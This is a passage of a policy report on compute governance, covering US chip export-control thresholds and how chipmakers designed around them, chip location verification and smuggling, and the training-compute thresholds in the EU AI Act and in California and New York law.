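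Both numbers closely match NVIDIA's A100. It performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 GB/s.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid it by weakening a chip on one of them. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s, and then the H800, an H100 with the same change. The H800 needed no licence, although it scored more than three times the performance threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, BIS acknowledged that chips the rule didn't cover offered "nearly comparable" capability for training.

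### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on connections and rewrote the arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. It therefore counts as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps per second at 16 bits:

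2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The rule also settles details that a manufacturer might dispute. It uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature, excluding speeds that rely on sparsity. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. This resolves an ambiguity in the 2022 text, which used the longest input or output, because AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits. Under the 2022 text, an H100 could score 15,824 or 31,648, depending on whether its bit length was read as 16 or 32.

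The other new variable was performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind used in modern chips) counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

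A data-centre chip falls under the rule if it fits any row of this table.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, BIS would by default refuse licence applications for exports to China. For lower-tier chips, an exporter could instead notify BIS 25 days before shipping and proceed if officials did not object.

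BIS added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided the H100 design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 line, but the rule would still cover them because their density would remain 19.4. Dividing the design into ten would avoid the rule, since each chip would have a TPP of 1,582, just under the floor of 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows training.

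NVIDIA found a cheaper way around the new test with the H20, which uses the same large die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic disabled. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is too low for the rows that start at 1,600. It is about as fast as a large single-die chip could be without coming under the rule. Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 mm², and a die of that size with a TPP of 2,400 would have a density of 2.8, well inside the lower tier.

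### The exemption for consumer chips

The 2023 rule exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. Such chips are covered above that threshold, but exporters can use the notification procedure. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites certain high-end gaming chips as an example of exempt products. BIS wanted to prevent fixed thresholds from covering more and more ordinary products as those products became faster.

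The exemption can make a chip's legal status depend on how it is packaged and marketed. NVIDIA sells one die, the AD102, in both data-centre and gaming products. The data-centre version, the L40, has a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of about 4.8, so it falls in the lower tier. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300. NVIDIA made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. That card is still faster than the L40, and its density would put it in the upper tier if NVIDIA marketed it for data centres, but it is exempt because it is marketed as a gaming card.

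The exemption spares officials the heavy paperwork of licensing every powerful gaming card, and the ceiling of 4,800 limits the performance of each exempt card. It takes more than three RTX 4090 Ds to match the TPP of one H100, and their smaller memories and slower connections make them poor substitutes in a large training run. But a buyer could physically fill a data centre with them. The exemption also relies largely on manufacturers for evidence of a chip's intended market. A later version of the notification procedure required exporters to submit a data sheet or similar document showing how the manufacturer had designed and marketed the chip.

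BIS was also dissatisfied with the wording, and in the same rule it asked the public how to define these chips more precisely. A treaty that borrowed the phrase would let each country's chip companies influence what the treaty covered. A performance ceiling would limit that influence, as it does in the American rule, but the ceiling would then provide most of the protection.

### Memory, quotas and the current rule

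Total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic but not memory, which matters a great deal for inference. To generate each word of an answer, a chip must read a large part of the model from memory, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP but faster memory.

| Chip | Links (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
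|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not on memory already packaged with a processor. In April 2025, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The government let sales resume that summer.

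By then BIS had also tried using TPP to add up the performance of all the chips a buyer received. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), issued in January 2025, extended licensing requirements to most of the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. One exception let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year, the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, to a single buyer outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Buyers in the most trusted countries had to sign a certification, but exporters reported it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The example data centre, with 20,000 H100-equivalents, holds about 316 million TPP. In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The quotas were therefore never tested, but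 they show that a regulator can measure different chips on one scale and add them up.

The current policy on the H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory, dates from January 2026. It follows President Trump's announcement the month before that the United States would allow H200 sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The new rule kept the 2023 definition but changed how officials decide on applications. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an application to export a chip from the United States to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

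These limits also appear to be based on existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and AMD's MI325X with 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s. BIS says the policy covers the H200, its equivalents and "less advanced chips", a description that fits the H20.

Sales to China also must not delay American orders, and the total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, memory and link speed. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), chips entering the United States for this test would presumably incur a 25% import tariff.

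The cap on sales is a ratio, so it rises as American purchases rise. If a manufacturer had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, enough for 25 data centres like the one in the example. Such a cap might preserve an American lead, but it would not limit how much computing power either country had.

The thresholds have been only one of the limits on sales under the policy. Before BIS issued the rule, the White House adviser David Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By late 2026 NVIDIA had stopped selling the licensed H200s, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

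### Military users and civilian buyers

The performance test applies equally to a Chinese weather service and a Chinese missile designer. BIS chose it because the same chips can train models for either, and it expected such models to improve weapons design, targeting and military planning. BIS also has controls that depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for specified American goods, and further rules restrict sales to a "military end user" or for a "military end use". These controls can apply to a chip too slow to meet the performance test.

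BIS has relied more on these checks since it relaxed its policy on fast chips in 2026. An applicant must now confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes. No prohibited party may use them remotely. The applicant must also list intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia and six other places, and describe how the data centre will screen its customers.

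If the example data centre were in China and held licensed H200s, the weather service could rent them but the defence contractor could not. The rule also partly covers the case of a chatbot company that later sells its model to an army. A cloud provider must commit not to transfer a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. However, BIS learns where the model goes later mainly through assurances that the exporter collects from its customer.

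Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, both critics of the policy, allege that this screening has already failed. According to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*, they claim that NVIDIA received approval to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese entities, some with reported military ties. Even if the shipments were approved, the chips may not have been delivered.

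Companies can also obtain computing power without importing chips into China. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has covered foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. BIS issued guidance restating the rule in response to reports that some subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia might have bought advanced chips without licences (Quartz, 2026). A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator can also need a licence to start using chips it already has for such a customer.

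That last provision brings export control closer to what a compute agreement would need, because it attaches legal consequences to some changes of use inside a data centre, which checks on shipments alone would miss. Officials still need a way to detect those changes.

### Checking location, user and use

BIS can test a chip before export, but most violations happen afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes checks that could be working within about a year. They cover where the chip is, who has it and what it is used for.

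Inspectors can check location by visiting, which is reliable but expensive, so Avellar would reserve visits for high-risk exports. An auditor can instead direct someone at the site to film a walkthrough. This is cheaper, but the owner could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

A third method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key that identifies it. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the challenge, the chip is at most 400 km from the server. A chip registered in Singapore could pass this test with a nearby server, but if someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem more distant but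 cannot make the signal travel faster. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is near an approved site, but not for finding a missing chip.

The check also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it reveals little during shipping and storage, when smugglers have good opportunities to divert chips. An owner who extracted the secret key could answer from a different device, so the check is only as secure as the hardware that holds the key. Avellar suggests using response times as a first screen and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

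The checks on users and uses rely on documents. Exporters can search corporate records for hidden owners and links to restricted organisations, but this helps only before a sale. They can also compare the buyer's declared use with its known business. A small property company that orders 5,000 AI chips would attract attention, but a cloud company's order would look normal whatever its customers planned to run, and checking what the chips actually run would require other tools.

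Avellar argues that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for export control because slowing a rival's purchases has some value. It is less suitable for an agreement that prohibits a single large training run, since one successful evasion could be enough to defeat the agreement. BIS also lacks the staff and technology to do much of the checking itself. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this would not close the gap, and no system yet exists for accrediting private auditors to help.

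### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Court cases give some idea of how much smuggling these checks would have to catch. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its article draws on NBC reporting. If the whole sum went on eight-chip servers at an assumed $300,000 to $400,000 each, it would represent 50,000 to 67,000 chips, or roughly three of the example data centres. The charges are allegations, and prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators find, so they cannot show the total amount of smuggling.

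The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps reveal diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

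The Chip Security Act leaves much to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the bill as letting the department choose inspections alone. Those inspections need only be "periodic", and Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items first. The remedies that nuclear inspectors use against borrowed fuel assemblies would also help here.

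According to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with one bill on chip sales and another on chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package, so mandatory location verification was still a proposal.

### What an agreement could borrow

A treaty could adopt the TPP formula almost unchanged. The formula settles the disputes over precision and sparsity, applies equally to American and Chinese chips, and relies on figures that a laboratory can test. At least one draft treaty already uses it. A treaty would need different laboratories, however, because the 2026 rule accepts only those headquartered in the United States, and China would presumably want joint or neutral ones.

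The thresholds would be more useful if they applied to a cluster's total TPP rather than to each chip. Under the 2023 definition, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 can need a licence while an H20 with 2,368 does not, which is why NVIDIA built the H20. If an agreement added up TPP across a site, 20,000 H20s would count as about 3,000 H100-equivalents, and making each chip 1% slower would barely change the total. The total would still understate the H20's value for inference, so an agreement covering inference would also need to count memory bandwidth.

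The US process for revising definitions would be much harder to copy in an international agreement. BIS closed the H800 loophole after a year because it could rewrite the definition on its own authority. It issued the January 2026 rule without public comment, and the rule took effect two days after the announcement. Parties to an agreement would have to negotiate each change, and one of them might benefit from the loophole. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out that such negotiations can be slow. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, and the IAEA's statute came into force eleven years later. A compute agreement would probably need a technical body that could update thresholds within limits set in advance.

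An agreement also could not adopt the purpose behind the US thresholds, which BIS adjusts to preserve a US lead and protect supplies for American customers. France's AI Commission, quoted by Bernabei and colleagues, complained that an earlier US order on AI helped to reinforce "American dominance". A party is unlikely to accept limits that a rival can raise or lower to suit the rival's own chip companies.

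Export controls also do not limit the chips that American companies keep in the United States or those that Chinese companies make for their own market, and an agreement would have to count both. The United States can respond to suspected smuggling by refusing the next shipment, but that threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

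## Training-compute thresholds in law: deciding which models are covered

Export controls classify chips, whereas laws on AI models place extra duties on a developer once the total compute used to train a model passes a set threshold. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, and the United States had a federal order of this kind until January 2025. These rules allow a company to train a model of any size if it notifies the regulator, publishes the required documents or assesses the risks.

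### The legal lines

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules on models for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes such capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, usually its developer, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

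The American laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act uses the same number, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Without the word "integer", a developer could argue that whole-number arithmetic does not count.

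| Instrument | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Signed October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025 |
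| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 operations | Published safety documents and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, on the New York State Senate website, replaced the whole article of law, so descriptions written before March are often out of date.

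A FLOP total alone would also cover computing that has little to do with general-purpose AI. California's definition therefore requires a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, is probably general-purpose. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the definition because it can do only one kind of work. In the example data centre, the weather service could keep training larger forecasting models without coming under the Act.

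### The revoked order's cluster rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the only one of the four instruments to cover hardware as well as training runs. It covered "dual-use foundation models" and required reports on any computing cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

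That is the theoretical speed of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster this size would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The example data centre has only a fifth of the threshold speed, so its owner would not have had to report it as a cluster, but a developer could have trained a reportable model there in five months.

The cluster definition left room for avoidance. It didn't specify a numerical precision, and an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so about 50,500 H100s could have met the threshold if measured at 8 bits. An owner with 120,000 H100s could also have put half in each of two linked buildings, and neither building would have reached 10^20 at 16 bits. A compute agreement could fix the precision problem with a formula like the one for total processing performance, but it would need a separate rule for linked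 sites.

### Estimating a total

The Commission's guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words from which the model learns. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

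6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, if it counts only the active parameters, and 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold, if it counts all of them. The lower figure is correct because FLOP should measure the computation the chips performed, but a treaty that gave only the formula would invite a dispute over which parameters to count.

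The other method uses the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is each chip's theoretical speed, U is utilisation and L is the duration in seconds. If the example data centre ran all its chips for 20 days at 40% utilisation, the total would be:

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 1.73 million ≈ 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP

A verifier with both estimates could compare them. Suppose the developer declared that those 20 days of computing had produced only the 100-billion-parameter model. The hardware estimate would exceed the design estimate by 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train another model the size of DeepSeek's V3. But the developer could explain the whole difference by claiming that utilisation was 26%, not 40%. The verifier could not check that claim from chip counts and dates alone, and would also need trustworthy utilisation records.

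The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. US export controls instead multiply a chip's speed by the bit length, so converting between the two measures requires knowing the precision of the training run. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on H100s can finish in roughly half the time without changing the total counted under the guidelines.

### What goes into the total

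The formulas are fairly uncontroversial. Most of the room for argument is over which computations to include, because developers now improve a model in several stages after pre-training, the first long run on general data. They fine-tune it on selected examples, some of which come from other models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

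| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns (distillation) | Does not count | Not mentioned |
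| Training separate reward models | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The European Commission derives its list from a general rule that providers should include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. That rule presumably covers both the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning and the adjustments that follow, although the guidelines do not discuss them separately.

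Whether the law covers a model can depend on how it treats synthetic data. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of training data, then trains on the best trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since there is no correction step.

- Original training: 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Writing 5 trillion tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP
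- Training on the trillion it kept: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total: 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

Under the guidelines, this model is above the 10^25 threshold. It would be below the threshold, at 9.8 × 10^24, if the rule ignored the discarded tokens, and at 9.6 × 10^24 if the rule counted only the training. The guidelines' wording might also let the developer get below the threshold by publishing the practice material, because public data is exempt. The exemption exists because developers cannot easily tell such data from other text on the internet. That is a reasonable concern for developers who download the data, but not for the company that generated it.

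A project ten times as large would be just as close to California's threshold, and SB 53 leaves unclear whether the compute used to generate training data counts toward it. The law lists compute for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

Distillation is the more serious omission for an agreement that limits capabilities. A developer can spend 10^26 FLOP training one large model and then train small ones to imitate it, each using far less than 10^25 FLOP. The original RAISE Act, as JD Supra describes it, covered a distilled model if its parent was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended Act instead follows California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and that definition has no distillation clause.

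### When another company modifies the model

If the original provider keeps training a model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. If a different company modifies the model, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifiers to reach this level, according to its *General FAQ*.

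The guidelines also cover some ways of splitting up a training run. If several teams train separate models and merge their parameters, the computation used for all of those models counts. If a consortium develops a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

But the one-third rule appears to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and an unrelated company then modifies it using another 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The first company never passed the threshold itself, and the second added 30% of the original compute, so it is not normally a provider. Neither would have a clear duty to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, and the Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, but a treaty would need a firmer rule.

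California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. SB 53 adds together the computing power used for the original run and later modifications, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". That wording probably excludes a small firm that makes minor changes to a very large model.

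### How regulators check the number

All these laws rely on developers to count their own training compute. In the EU, a provider should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, report the estimate to two significant figures, and explain its method.

The guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. An honest provider could therefore report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used almost 1.29 × 10^25. That tolerance is sensible for a notification duty, because providers often have to estimate before training ends. Under an agreement that banned runs above a threshold, a cheat could hide a violation within that margin, much as one could within the measurement error at a nuclear reprocessing plant.

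Penalties support the self-reporting. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, and SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report certain dangers or violations. Both systems rely on courts, company records and employees who are free to speak, and neither measures what a cluster computes. An inspectorate could not assume that a rival state would have such courts, records or employees.

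Laws also differ in when they begin to apply. The EU's duties begin when a provider places a model on the European market, but the European Commission interprets this to include some internal use, such as running a model in a process essential to a service that the company sells. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may therefore be covered. California's definition applies earlier, once a developer has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and large developers must report on risks from internal use. An agreement to limit training would have to apply at least that early, since a state could otherwise train a prohibited model and avoid the limit by not selling it.

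### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on what the system is used for, not who uses it, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that can go into civilian or military aircraft. The Act's military exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose the chatbot company in the example data centre trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, sells access to the public in Europe and licenses the same model to a defence ministry. The public sales bring the model under the Act, so the company must notify the Commission,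 test the model and secure it. The ministry's own military system remains outside the Act. According to recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for both excluded and civilian purposes must comply, and so must a military system that someone later uses for civilian work.

If the defence contractor trained a separate model of the same size for the ministry alone, it would very probably have no obligations to the Commission. The text leaves a little doubt, because the exclusion refers to AI systems while the 10^25 threshold applies to models.

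California's SB 53, by contrast, has no general exclusion for military models, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that sells to both the public and the Pentagon is still covered, though its risk assessments need not consider what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model.

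Both arrangements suit laws about consumer and public safety. In a compute agreement, an exclusion like the EU's would let a party train a model of any size as long as it was only for military use, and its rivals would worry most about those training runs.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

A threshold on training compute is useful only if the amount of compute roughly predicts what a model can do. It does for models built with similar methods. Developers have repeatedly found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as they increase the parameters, data and computation. The relationship is much weaker for particular abilities, such as writing malicious code, and across models of different ages.

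The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She says that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds assume regulators can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also points out that a FLOP count misses gains from better data and from improvements after training. Her examples include small models that outperform much larger, older ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon 180B, released a year earlier.

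That comparison makes compute look like a worse measure than it is, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon, the older model, was more than 20 times as large but took only about five times the computation. A fivefold difference in one year is still enough to undermine a fixed threshold.

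DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a harder case. DeepSeek built it by training its V3 model further. According to the company, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Pre-training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model close to the best then available was below the EU threshold unless the later stages used about twice that much compute.

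Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, published the same year as Hooker's essay. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy and should not by itself determine which precautions a developer takes, but they recommend it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can in principle check it, and a threshold exempts the many small developers whose models are unlikely to be dangerous.

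Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger than Hooker's for laws like the EU's, where crossing the threshold leads to notification and tests, and regulators can designate a model that the threshold misses. Their argument is harder to apply to an agreement that prohibits runs above a certain size. The threshold alone would then decide which runs are banned, with no second stage to correct its errors, so Hooker's objection would be much stronger.

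### How algorithmic progress moves the line

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast better training methods reduce the compute a model needs. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold saving each year (range 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). A later Epoch paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), produced somewhat higher estimates from benchmark scores, so a sixfold annual saving is also worth considering.

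If the training compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 FLOP after about 2.1 years at a threefold rate, or about 1.3 years at a sixfold rate.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3x a year | FLOP needed at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
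| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

After five years at the slower rate, the total would be below even the Commission's 10^23 threshold for identifying general-purpose models. About 100 H100s could finish the run in 12 days. Inspectors would then be looking for a few racks rather than a large building with its own power supply.

The lower rows of the table are the least reliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments, most innovations gave small models only modest savings. Much of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage grows with scale. If this pattern holds, developers will keep making large runs more efficient without making tiny ones equally powerful. Negotiators could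 reasonably plan on a roughly tenfold fall in the first two years, but should be much less confident about a several-hundredfold fall in five.

Computation at inference also weakens the proxy, as Daley noted of reasoning models. When the 100-billion-parameter model writes a 500-token answer, it performs about 10^14 operations. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about 10^16 operations and may be considerably better, but the training total is still 9.0 × 10^24. The EU guidelines count inference only when it generates training data, and the American laws do not mention it.

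A regulator could test models with large amounts of inference compute before setting the threshold. An agreement could also limit the hardware available for both training and inference, which would avoid having to tell them apart but would restrict far more civilian activity.

### Capability tests, company size and revision

The EU's legal test is already capability, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it. The provider can submit benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as an argument because it considers that the underlying risk remains. It can also designate a model below the threshold as covered. The criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of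 parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output.

The capability route is less developed than the compute route. The law provides for official benchmarks and indicators, but the Commission listed systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models.

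The main difficulty with using capability tests in an agreement is timing. Nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then its owner can copy it. Tests during training would help, but they would require access to unfinished models, which governments and companies guard closely. Capability tests would therefore work better for adjusting a compute threshold from year to year than for replacing it.

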